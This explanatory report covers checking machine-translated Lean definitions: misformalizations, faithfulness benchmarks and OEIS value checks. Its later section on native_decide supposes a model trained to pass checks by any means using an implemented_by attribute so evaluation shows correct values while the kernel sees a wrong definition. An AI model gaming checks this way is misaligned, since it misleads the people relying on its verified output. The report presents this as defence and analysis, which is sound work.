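# Checking machine-translated mathematical definitions against known values

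## Formal definitions and what a proof assistant does not check

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs as code and checking the proofs by machine. Mathematicians call mathematics written this way a formalization, and use the same word for the act of writing it. Autoformalization is formalization done by a program, today usually a language model working from ordinary prose. The proof assistant rejects badly formed code and proofs with gaps, but it cannot check whether a definition matches what the original text meant, so a definition can pass every check and still define the wrong thing.

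One remedy is to compare the formal definition with values that mathematicians already know. For example, a function meant to count the divisors of a number should return 4 for 6. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of number sequences, contains a very large number of such values.

### Lean and its kernel

Proof assistants have existed for decades. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is now the most popular among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. People used to write formalizations by hand, which was slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an autoformalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines of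 Lean and took 11 days. No one will read a proof that long, so it matters what the proof assistant checks.

Every expression in Lean has a type, which fixes what kind of thing it is, such as a natural number, a set of numbers or a statement. Lean rejects expressions whose types do not fit together. The type of a proof is the statement it proves. People and models rarely write a proof out in full. Instead they write tactics, which are commands that construct the detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel then checks the result. The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, describes a minimal kernel that only checks these finished proofs, so a bug in a tactic cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. For the same reason, the kernel rejects a language model's invalid proofs, however unreliable the model is.

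The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, which the kernel accepted because of a missing check. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). By October Lean came with four additional kernels, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof that one of them is consistent. The guarantee is strong and getting stronger, but it covers only whether a proof proves its formal statement.

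A proof assistant does not check whether a formal statement is the intended one. The strictest procedure in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* rebuilds the proof in a sandbox and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy, but it still assumes that the trusted copy was written correctly. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give an example in which "every prime greater than 2 is odd" is translated into a statement about a prime p with the added hypothesis p = 4. No such prime exists, so the conclusion follows trivially and the kernel accepts a vacuous theorem.

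### A definition and its wrong twin

The number of divisors of n is the number of whole numbers that divide n with nothing left over. Here is one way to write that in Lean:

```lean
import Mathlib

def numDivisors (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.range (n + 1)).filter (fun d => d ∣ n)).card
```

The `import` line loads Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics for Lean. On the next line, `def` begins the definition of `numDivisors`. The brackets declare one input, n, of type ℕ (the natural numbers), and the second `: ℕ` declares that the output has the same type. In the last line, `Finset.range (n + 1)` is the finite set of natural numbers below n + 1, that is, 0 through n. `filter` keeps each d that divides n, and `card` counts those that remain. For n = 6, the filter keeps 1, 2, 3 and 6, so the result is 4.

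If the author forgets `.card`, Lean rejects the definition, because the last line then produces a set where the line above it promised a number. Type checking catches a great many slips of this sort. But suppose the author writes `n` in place of `n + 1`:

```lean
def numDivisors (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.range n).filter (fun d => d ∣ n)).card
```

This definition compiles. The range now stops at n − 1, so n is no longer counted among its own divisors, and the value at 6 is 3. It correctly defines the number of proper divisors, but under the wrong name.

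A formalization is faithful if it has the same mathematical content as the text it translates. A misformalization is one that the software accepts but that is not faithful. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) gives each formalization x two yes-or-no labels. The first, V(x), is 1 when x passes the prover's checks and 0 when it fails them. The second, M(x), is 1 when x means the same as the original text and 0 when it does not. A correct formalization needs both, and a misformalization has V(x) = 1 and M(x) = 0. Lean computes only V.

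"The same content" is hard to define because two competent people will formalize one sentence in different ways. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) therefore defines faithfulness relative to a random draw from the formalizations that competent mathematicians would accept, rather than a single model answer. A candidate is ε-faithful if, with probability at least 1 − ε, one can prove it equivalent to the formalization drawn. This definition is meant for statements. For functions, the natural counterpart is equal outputs on every input, but acceptable definitions can still differ on edge cases. The correct `numDivisors` above returns 1 at n = 0 because 0 divides itself, while a definition built on Mathlib's set of divisors returns 0 because that set is empty for 0 by convention. Most textbooks only count the divisors of positive numbers, so a mathematician would probably accept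 either version.

### How a wrong definition spreads

A Lean definition adds a name for a longer expression, and the kernel may replace the name with that expression wherever it occurs, as The Lean Language Reference's *Definitions* explains. A theorem about `numDivisors` is therefore about whatever the body of the definition contains. Under the wrong version, which counts only proper divisors, one can prove that if `numDivisors n = 2` then n is the square of a prime. The proof is sound, because the numbers with exactly two proper divisors are the squares of primes (4, 9, 25, 49 and so on). But the statement is false if `numDivisors` is read as counting all divisors, since 7 has exactly two divisors and is not a square. Other theorems are true under both versions, such as that a positive n never has more than n divisors, so they give a reader no reason to suspect the definition.

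Libraries make the problem of wrong definitions worse. They are useful because once a result is in Mathlib, anyone can build on it without understanding its proof (MIT lecture notes, 2026). But people can build on a wrong definition in the same way, and the proof assistant will still accept each later proof.

A wrong statement has a fair chance of being noticed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it can succeed, so anyone who tries to prove it will discover the error. A definition comes with no proof to attempt, so an author can get one wrong without running into any difficulty.

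A single theorem can depend on many lines of unread definitions. The same post discusses a machine-checked proof, announced by the company Axiom, of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and around 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that the statement depends on. The post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The author considers the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement to be by far the strongest evidence that it is right. The proof is evidence because a garbled classification would most likely be false, but a freshly translated definition with no theorem attached lacks this support.

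Mathlib is in a better position because human experts review what goes into it. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* reports that it held 134,678 definitions and 283,067 theorems in July 2026. For a theorem that Mathlib does not already state, the guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. They warn that it is very easy to write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` when it does not state the Riemann hypothesis.

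### Arithmetic that differs from the textbook

Some misformalizations are slips, like the missing + 1. Others come from Lean's conventions about numbers, which are consistent and well documented but differ from what a mathematician means on paper.

| On the natural numbers | In Lean | On paper |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest natural number | 0 | 0 or 1, depending on the author |
| 2 − 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 / 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
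| 1 / 0 | 0 | undefined |

The *Natural Numbers* chapter of The Lean Language Reference describes subtraction as truncated at 0 and division as discarding the remainder. A participant in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the record of the Lean community's forum, explained to a beginner that subtraction takes two naturals and must return a natural, so it cannot return −1. Division has the same type, which is why it gives 3 rather than 3.5.

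Division by zero is a slightly different matter, because 1 / 0 = 0 holds in Lean for rational and real numbers too. Lean's functions must return something for every input of the right type, and where mathematics leaves the result undefined the library picks a convenient "junk value". The convenience is real. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023) the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the standard example, the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c. Over the real numbers it holds in Lean with no need to add "provided c is not 0", since both sides are 0 in that case. (Over the natural numbers the rule fails for another reason: (1 + 1)/2 is 1, but 1/2 + 1/2 is 0 + 0.)

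A translator who copies a formula symbol by symbol can run into any of these. On paper, 2 − 3 + 5 is 4, but in Lean's natural numbers it is 5. The number of pairs in a set of n objects is n(n − 1)/2, which is 6 for n = 4. In Lean, `n * (n - 1) / 2` also gives 6, but `n * ((n - 1) / 2)` gives 4, because 3 / 2 is rounded down to 1 before the multiplication. The usual fix is to convert to integers or rationals before subtracting or dividing, which works well if the author notices that the conversion is needed.

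Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a misformalization of this kind on purpose. The Goldbach conjecture holds that every even number n from 4 on is the sum of two primes, p and q. Karazoupis replaced p + q = n with p + q − n = 0. The two are equivalent over the integers, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers is truncated, so the second equation also holds whenever p + q is less than n. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy it for every even n from 6 upwards. The resulting theorem passed all six kernel checks that Karazoupis ran. An audit in ordinary integer arithmetic then checked 999,998 even targets and found that the pair was wrong for all of them except 6. None of the kernels had made an error, so running more would not have helped. Evaluating the formula at a single target, 20, was enough to expose the problem.

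### Definitions that run and definitions that do not

A formula like that can be evaluated only if Lean can execute it. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and `numDivisors` is an ordinary program, so the command `#eval numDivisors 6` prints 4. Such definitions are computable. An author can also mark a definition `noncomputable`, which, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Modifiers*, exempts it from compilation. Lean still checks its types, and people can still prove theorems about it, but it contains no code to execute. A definition that depends on noncomputable ones for its values generally must be marked `noncomputable` too, or Lean reports the error described in The Lean Language Reference's *lean.dependsOnNoncomputable*.

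*Sequencelib* (Moreira and Stubbs, 2026), a project to formalize the OEIS in Lean, defines the powers of primes (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11, ...) in two ways. The first definition uses Mathlib's function `nth`, which returns the n-th number with a given property. Because `nth` accepts any property, including ones that no program can decide, Lean has no code for it and the definition is noncomputable. The second definition is computable, and the numbers are easy to list by hand. In Lean, "noncomputable" describes how a definition is written, so the values of a noncomputable definition may still be easy to find.

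One can still prove a test lemma (a statement such as "the fifth term is 5") for a noncomputable definition, though Moreira and Stubbs observe that this can be harder than for a computable one.

### What an OEIS entry contains

Neil Sloane started the OEIS in 1964. It now has more than 390,000 sequences and gains roughly 10,000 a year, by Moreira and Stubbs' count. Each sequence has an entry identified by the letter A followed by six digits. The divisor counts are A000005, the Fibonacci numbers are A000045, and the powers of two are A000079.

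An entry begins with a short description in words, which for A000005 is essentially "the number of divisors of n". The listed terms follow, starting 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3, 4 and running for about three lines. A translator formalizes the description, and the listed terms serve as reference values. Most entries also include comments, formulas, citations, links to related sequences and often short programs that compute the terms.

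The offset is the index of the first term. A000005 has offset 1, because its first term counts the divisors of 1, while the Fibonacci numbers and the powers of two have offset 0. The offset field also contains a second number, the position of the first term larger than 1 in absolute value, which does not affect the indexing. Offsets often cause confusion because a Lean function on ℕ always starts at 0. The correct `numDivisors` gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 on the inputs 0 to 4. Compared term by term with the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, it appears to go wrong at the second term, but only because the two lists are misaligned by one place.

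Many entries also have a b-file, a plain text table with one index and one term per line, which often runs to 1,000 or 10,000 terms. If nobody has contributed a longer table, the b-file repeats the listed terms. Editors also sort entries with short tags called keywords. "Nonn" means that no term is negative, "more" means that more terms are wanted, and "hard" means that the next terms are difficult to compute. An entry tagged "more" or "hard" may have only a handful of reference values, and its b-file is unlikely to add many more.

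## How language models translate definitions, and where they go wrong

In early autoformalization, a model read a statement and wrote its formal version in one reply. As of 2026, the usual tool is an agent, a language model that works in a loop and can search a library, edit files and compile its own code.

### The translation loop

For a single definition, the loop runs roughly like this:

1. The model receives the text of the definition together with its context, such as the surrounding prose, the notation and any earlier definitions it relies on.
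2. It searches Mathlib for notions that already exist, using search engines such as Loogle and LeanSearch.
3. It drafts the definition in Lean.
4. Lean compiles the draft.
5. If there are errors, the messages go back to the model, which revises the draft and compiles again, until the code passes or the budget runs out.

This loop usually corrects some kinds of mistakes. If a model forgets the `.card` in `numDivisors`, the error message gives the position in the file, and a current model can easily repair the mistake. The missing `+ 1` produces no error message, so the loop ends with the definition still wrong.

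The search step saves work and brings in definitions that experts have reviewed, but a definition may not mean what its name suggests. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a large Google DeepMind-led collection of research problems in Lean, includes an example. An early version of a problem by Paul Erdős used Mathlib's `Partition` to express that pieces of a group cover the group. For subgroups, however, `Partition` only requires the pieces to generate the group. The even integers and the multiples of 3 together generate all the integers, because 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 1, 5 or 7. The code compiled, and the maintainers later replaced `Partition` with their own definition.

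Agents that translate whole books need planning on top of the basic loop. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with four roles. A planner reads the state of the project and writes instructions for the next cycle. A worker then states each theorem in full with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, checks that this skeleton compiles, and replaces each `sorry` with a proof. An evaluator scores the cycle's progress from −2 to 2. After four consecutive cycles without a positive score, the software calls in a consultant. The planner and worker are both Claude Opus 4.6. None of the agents keep memory between cycles, so they communicate through files. Fixed rules stop the worker from committing code that does not build.

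A definition usually has no `sorry` to remove, so once it compiles, little in such a loop prompts the worker to revisit it unless a later proof fails.

### What compiler feedback can repair

The compiler does not receive the source text, so its error messages cannot report where the translation differs from it. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang et al., 2026) notes that this also affects training. Most models for formal mathematics are trained by reinforcement learning on whether Lean accepts their output, so a formalization that compiles but proves the wrong theorem counts as a success.

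A repair can also lose meaning that the rejected draft had. Suppose a model translates "the average of two natural numbers" as follows:

```lean
def average (a b : ℕ) : ℕ := ((a : ℚ) + b) / 2
```

Lean rejects this because the formula produces a rational number (ℚ), but the definition declares a natural-number output. Changing the output type to ℚ fixes the problem. Deleting the `: ℚ` in the formula also removes the error, but Lean then uses natural-number division, which gives 1 as the average of 1 and 2. Both versions compile, with no sign from the compiler that the second is wrong.

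In *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs*, Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2025) studied a more basic obstacle, which was getting a proof assistant to accept a model's definitions at all. They collected 56 definitions from Wikipedia's machine learning pages (Def_Wiki, with 10 for development and 46 for testing) and 30 from seven conference papers (Def_ArXiv). They chose machine learning because its concepts are fairly complex and few of them were likely to be in formal libraries already, where a model could have memorized them. They had GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeekMath 7B translate the definitions into the language of Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant.

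Isabelle accepted 5 of GPT-4o's 46 Wikipedia definitions and 4 of the 30 from papers. On miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level and competition problems, it accepted about a quarter. The researchers sorted most of the errors into three classes:

- **Syntax errors**, where the code breaks Isabelle's rules for writing expressions.
- **Undefined items**, where the code uses a name that Isabelle cannot find.
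- **Type errors**, where the parts of an expression do not fit together.

Undefined items were the most common error for GPT-4o and appeared in half of its Wikipedia translations. Often the model had imported the wrong library. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, gives the probability that item i beats item j as pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). GPT-4o wrote the right formula but imported only Isabelle's basic library, which does not contain the real numbers.

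When the researchers supplied suitable imports without changing the body of the code, the number of accepted Wikipedia definitions rose from 5 to 16. Undefined items became much rarer, but syntax and type errors increased because fixing one problem often exposed another. When the relevant library definitions were in the prompt, the number fell to 9. Feedback helped a little. Telling GPT-4o only whether its code was correct raised the original 5 to 6, and detailed error messages worked better.

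All of these figures count code that Isabelle accepted, so they say nothing about how many of the accepted definitions were faithful.

### How far compiling is from being faithful

Models now have much less trouble getting short statements to compile. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models without tools on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level theorems in Lean. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's translations, 96.5% compiled and 95.3% were faithful. The gap between the two rates averaged only 2.1 percentage points across the 16 models.

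The gap is far larger on ShadowBench, the researchers' own benchmark. It contains 178 problems from postgraduate to research level. Each is a theorem with its proof in ordinary language, and the system has to write both in Lean. The best system was Claude Code running Opus 4.8 with Numina-Lean-Agent, which adds tools for search and compilation. It compiled 61.8% of the problems, but only 11.2% were faithful.

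The test for faithfulness uses auxiliary theorems that the researchers call shadows. Let T be the intended statement and S₁, ..., Sₙ its shadows, chosen so that together they are equivalent to T. If a model produces the statement T′, Lean checks two things:

- T′ implies each of S₁, ..., Sₙ.
- S₁, ..., Sₙ together imply T′.

If both hold, T′ is equivalent to T, even if the model phrased it differently. Two mathematicians judged compiled outputs from six agent set-ups, and the test matched their verdicts 98.8% of the time. It never passed a statement they rejected, but it did not pass 7% of those they accepted, so the 11.2% figure may be slightly too low.

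The best system's 110 compiled outputs divide up as follows:

| Result of the checks | Outputs | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions hold | 20 | Faithful |
| Only the intended theorem implies the output | 20 | A missing conclusion or an added assumption |
| Only the output implies the intended theorem | 5 | An added conclusion or a missing assumption |
| Neither direction goes through | 65 | Various |

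Without Numina-Lean-Agent, the same agent produced code that compiled for 20.2% of the problems and was faithful for 2.8%. The tools' better search and additional compiler feedback tripled the compile rate, but the share of compiled code that was faithful rose only from about 14% (5 of 36) to 18% (20 of 110).

ShadowBench tests theorems, so it provides only indirect evidence about definitions. Still, its reference solutions average 4.5 auxiliary declarations per problem, while ProofNet's contain none. Models seem to lose a statement's meaning more often when they have to define its terms themselves, although ShadowBench's statements are also longer and more often have several conclusions.

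Jana and colleagues' system, AIProver, trains its model with a reward that includes semantic correctness, and uses the same reward to improve the software around the model. As an add-on to Claude Code, it raised the share of semantically correct translations from 41.9% to 79.8% on the team's own benchmark. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from rewarding semantic correctness, because Numina-Lean-Agent, which they describe as optimizing only for type correctness, reached 72.5% in the same role. Numina-Lean-Agent scored only 11.2% on ShadowBench, so scores from the two benchmarks should not be compared directly.

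### Whole textbooks

*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoformBot, a Meta system that runs thousands of agents on one project. An orchestrator reads a textbook and draws up a graph of tasks, in which work on a theorem starts only when the definitions it uses are ready. Workers formalize the pieces in separate copies of the code, and reviewers inspect the results before these are added to the shared library. When a task fails, another agent studies the attempt and writes a guide that the next worker must read.

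The team ran AutoformBot on 26 open-access textbooks, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, and obtained over 45,000 declarations (definitions, theorems and lemmas) in about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to SourcePulse's *atlas-lean by facebookresearch*, a summary of the code repository, these declarations cover 71.3% of the statements the team set out to formalize.

Rammal and colleagues recognize that code can compile and still be "degenerate". In one of their examples, an agent proves a theorem only for the integers modulo a prime, when the book states it for all groups. In another, a definition builds in a property that the book proves as a separate theorem. Their software flags some suspicious patterns, such as definitions with no real content, and three language models then score each statement for faithfulness. In slides about the project, Meta (2026) lists the reliance on model judges as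 a limitation and also warns of duplicates, because the agents formalized most of the books in isolation.

Meek and colleagues audited three agent-written libraries. The first was their own, based on a textbook about numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib hardly covers. Their agent fully formalized 84 of the book's 175 statements and stated another 12 without completing the proofs. The second was a library on algebraic combinatorics by an earlier system, RepoProver. The third came from *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which turned 479 textbook pages on real and convex analysis into 153,853 lines of Lean in about three weeks.

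For each statement, a language model judged whether the Lean version implied the textbook version, and vice versa. If the Lean version did not imply the textbook version, the statement generally counted as different from its source. The judge found that 42% of statements in the numerical analysis library were different, compared with 25% of M2F's and 18% of RepoProver's. The M2F figure means less than the others because, for all but 30 of 1,864 entries, the judge compared the code with a description that M2F had written. Two of the researchers rechecked 20 verdicts from their own library and agreed with 18.

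The differences confirmed by hand fall into a few patterns. The most common was leaving something out. Definition 312A in the textbook introduces three related quantities (elementary, internal and derivative weights), and the agent defined only the last. That translation would be incomplete even if every value of the function were right. Other formalizations added assumptions, including two definitions with conditions that are not in the book. The agent also restricted parameters. The book has a theorem about n × n matrices for every n, but the agent proved seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to 7.

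Both of the judge's mistakes in the sample were false alarms. In one, the textbook calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition instead takes the constant as an input, and adding "there exists a constant such that" gives the textbook definition. Mathlib often writes definitions this way, but the judge treated the input as an extra assumption.

A wrong definition in the middle of a library can go unnoticed for a long time. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that an agent translating a logic textbook left out a condition at the very end of a long definition of a system of proof rules. The condition allows the step from a statement about y to the same statement about everything only if y is arbitrary, meaning that none of the assumptions in force mention it. Without the condition, one could assume that y is even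 and conclude that every number is even.

Earlier checks had missed the omission. An agent working on a later theorem then failed repeatedly on the cases that this rule produced, and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert can resolve this by tracing the dependencies back to the faulty definition. Without that help, agents that inherit a wrong declaration tend to work around it, so even more code depends on the error.

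### Correct definitions that are hard to use

A definition can be mathematically correct and still be a bad one. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, had Claude Code formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. They wrote the formal statement themselves, using only existing Mathlib definitions, so that the agent could not make the theorem trivial by choosing convenient definitions. According to Jana and colleagues, mathematicians also supplied the target statements for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. For the vanishing theorem, Claude Code followed a textbook proof and finished in nine working days, with about 5,000 lines of code.

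One of the two, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the result as if it were a contribution to a library. The proof had the right overall shape, which the authors call remarkable. The definitions were the weakest part. The agent had introduced 62, and the reviewer considered only one well made.

The objection was that nobody else could build on the other 61. Some were too narrow. The agent defined finitely generated subsheaves only for sheaves of abelian groups on a topological space, because the proof needed nothing more, although the idea applies much more widely. Others were new names for existing things. One stated that n is less than the dimension of a space, which can be written with a single `<`. Another, `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, was equivalent to Mathlib's `sheafSections` and unrelated to most of the words in its name. Such duplicates cause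 real problems because Lean's automatic tactics often fail to treat the two names as equivalent.

The agents then spent about two weeks revising the code in response to the review. File names, theorem statements and many of the proofs improved, but the definitions did not noticeably improve. Ilin and Nugent think this is because requests such as "rename this file" or "generalize this theorem" have a clear end point, whereas a good definition depends on uses that nobody has needed yet. Comparing values would not help either, because a redundant copy of a Mathlib definition returns the correct values.

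### Three levels of misformalization

*Formal Conjectures* contains 7,559 statements, and its maintainers have recorded 291 misformalizations that contributors found and fixed. The maintainers sort these into three levels by where the error came from. At the translation level, the text was accurate and explicit, but the formalizer mistranslated it. At the underspecified level, the text was accurate but incomplete. At the source level, the text was not what its author intended.

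| Level | Type | What went wrong | Fixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean groups or reads the symbols differently than the writer expected | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | A Lean type or operation behaves differently than the writer expected | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The code omits or alters part of what the text says | 140 (48%) |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The text relies on something that specialists take for granted | 23 (8%) |
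| Source | Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a mathematical error or does not say what it meant | 1 (0.3%) |

Here is a semantic error in a definition. The project needed a name for polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and the first version was:

```lean
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
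```

This requires the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. But Mathlib gives every polynomial a coefficient at every i, and those above the degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial satisfies the definition. The corrected version stops at the degree:

```lean
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Trying the first version on 1 + x would have exposed the problem at once. The project now encourages contributors to supply proved test lemmas with each new definition.

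Programs can find some semantic errors because the risky operations are known in advance. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) wrote checkers that look for patterns such as subtraction of natural numbers or division without a guard against zero. Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems, the checkers raised 4,833 findings. Lean certified a defect for 398 of these, for example with a counterexample. A misrepresentation is harder to catch this way. Unless omitting a condition makes the statement false or trivial, only a comparison with the text can show that the condition is missing.

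For the underspecified level, take a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open questions. It concerns two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 elements, and asks whether some sum of an element of A and an element of B must be composite. The first formalization began with the first line below, and the correction with the second:

```lean
∀ (N ≥ (1 : ℕ))
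∀ᶠ (N : ℕ) in Filter.atTop
```

The first line covers every N from 1 upwards. At N = 1, both sets can be {1}, the only sum is 2, and 2 is prime, so the answer is trivially no. The second line covers all sufficiently large N, a condition that Green's text doesn't state but a number theorist would assume.

The single mathematical error at the source level concerns Erdős Problem 728. Given positive constants ε and C, the problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both greater than εn, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. It also requires a + b to exceed n by more than C log n. The formalization copied this last condition as the first line below:

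```lean
a + b > n + C * Real.log n
a + b > n + C * Real.log n ∧ a + b < n + C' * Real.log n
```

As written, the problem is far too easy. If ε is less than 1, a = b = n is a solution for large n, because both products equal n!·n! and 2n is greater than n + C log n. The correction, in the second line, adds an upper limit on a + b, with C′ any constant greater than C, and requires ε to be small. The first formalization matched the published wording, so carefully comparing the two would not have revealed the mistake.

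Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 cases, or 87%, but this figure doesn't isolate the errors of language models, because people wrote the early entries by hand and only more recent contributions come mostly from AI tools. The count also includes only errors that somebody noticed. An audit of 100 statements from an early release found 14 that were unfaithful, even though contributions go through human review. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove as stated, and three were weaker than the original claims.

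## How a value check works, step by step

A value check needs a formal definition, some inputs, and a reference value for each input. Moreira and Stubbs built a server for this job, OEIS-LT, as part of Sequencelib. People, scripts and AI agents can all send it requests. It has four main commands:

- `gen` translates a function from a small programming language into Lean.
- `compile` tries to compile a piece of Lean code.
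- `eval` runs a definition on given inputs and compares the outputs with given values.
- `prove` tries to prove that the definition takes given values.

### A request for the powers of two

Moreira and Stubbs illustrate `eval` with the powers of two. The request has these parts:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Command | `eval` |
| Source | `def PowersOfTwo (n : ℕ) : ℕ := 2^n` |
| Inputs with expected values | (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 8) |
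| Tag | A000079 |

The server then goes through six steps:

1. It parses the source, which means turning the text into a tree of Lean syntax. A missing bracket ends the check here.
2. It confirms that the tree contains a definition, and not a theorem or some other command.
3. It type-checks the definition.
4. For each pair, it builds the expression that applies the function to the input, and type-checks that too. For (3, 8) the expression is `PowersOfTwo 3`.
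5. It evaluates the expression, which gives 8.
6. It compares the result with the expected value, also 8.

All four pairs agree, so the definition passes. If a model had written `2 * n` instead, the outputs would have been 0, 2, 4 and 6. That definition gives the correct values at 1 and 2, so it would have passed if the request had included only those two inputs.

The request includes the expected values. The tag only identifies the sequence, so the sender has to get the terms from the OEIS and pair each one with its index. When Moreira and Stubbs ran the server on thousands of sequences, they used every term in the main entry and, if the sequence had a b-file, a uniform sample of 100 terms from it.

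For definitions that run quickly, checking the values takes little more time than compiling the code, which a translation agent has to do anyway. On a 16-core machine with eight clients sending requests at once, the median `eval` request took 12 milliseconds and the median `compile` request took 10. With 300 clients, the medians were 28 and 21 milliseconds.

### Evaluating a value and proving it

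The `eval` command runs the definition as compiled code. The `prove` command aims for a stronger result, a theorem that the kernel accepts. By hand, one could write it like this:

```lean
theorem powersOfTwo_three : PowersOfTwo 3 = 8 := by decide
```

The tactic `decide` checks whether the statement is true by unfolding the definitions in it. The kernel replaces `PowersOfTwo 3` with `2 ^ 3`, calculates 8, and accepts the theorem. This theorem is a test lemma and can stay in the library next to the definition. If somebody later changes the definition so that the value is no longer 8, the proof will stop compiling.

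A value theorem checks a definition only if the expected value comes from a source other than the definition. When the `prove` command is given an input without an expected value, the server computes the value from the definition and then proves that the definition gives that value. Given `2 * n` and the input 3, it would prove that the value is 6. This theorem is true, but it can't be used to check whether the definition gives the powers of two. Sequencelib can also generate value theorems automatically when an author tags a definition with an OEIS number, and it computes those values from the definition too. In the large run, Moreira and Stubbs avoided the problem by comparing each definition with the OEIS before proving anything about it.

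Proofs take longer than evaluations. The `prove` command was only slightly slower in the timing test (15 milliseconds with eight clients). In the large run, however, the software tried to prove 100 values per sequence, or as many as were known, and fell back to 50 and then 25 if that took too long. For 908 of the 25,457 definitions that had passed evaluation, it proved some values but fewer than the maximum. Some definitions also evaluate well but are hard to unfold in a proof. The Lean Language Reference warns that `decide` can get stuck on well-founded recursion, where Lean needs a separate proof that the recursion ends.

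### Why strict checkers reject `native_decide`

Evaluation relies on more software than a kernel proof does. Here is a definition that passes the powers-of-two check and is wrong:

```lean
def powTwo (n : ℕ) : ℕ := 2 ^ n

@[implemented_by powTwo]
def PowersOfTwo (n : ℕ) : ℕ := 2 * n
```

The attribute on the line that starts with `@` makes the compiler run `powTwo` wherever a program calls `PowersOfTwo`. Programmers use it to substitute faster code, and Lean does not check that the two functions agree. `#eval PowersOfTwo 3` therefore prints 8. But every theorem about `PowersOfTwo` is about `2 * n`, so the kernel will accept a proof that `PowersOfTwo 3 = 6`.

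A model is unlikely to write this by accident, but it might if training has rewarded it for passing checks by any means. One can reject candidates that contain such attributes, or prove a few of the values in the kernel, where the trick has no effect.

The tactic `native_decide` brings the same weakness into proofs. According to Lean's documentation, it compiles the statement, runs it, and, if the answer is "true", adds an axiom saying so, which the kernel accepts without proof. With the definition above, `native_decide` would prove that `PowersOfTwo 3` is 8 and `decide` would prove that it is 6. Together these give 8 = 6, a contradiction from which one can prove anything.

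Such a disagreement can also arise unintentionally. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug in a low-level Lean function that extracts part of a string. At an extremely large position, the function's definition gives the empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. The security firm used this mismatch to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The Lean developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report, and fixed the remaining mismatch five days later. A value check on ordinary sequences would be very unlikely to trigger this bug, but it shows that compiled code and the logical definition can differ even in Lean's own library.

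In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) objected that using `native_decide` means trusting both the compiler and "an unbounded set of extensions" to it, because any library can add replacements like the one above.

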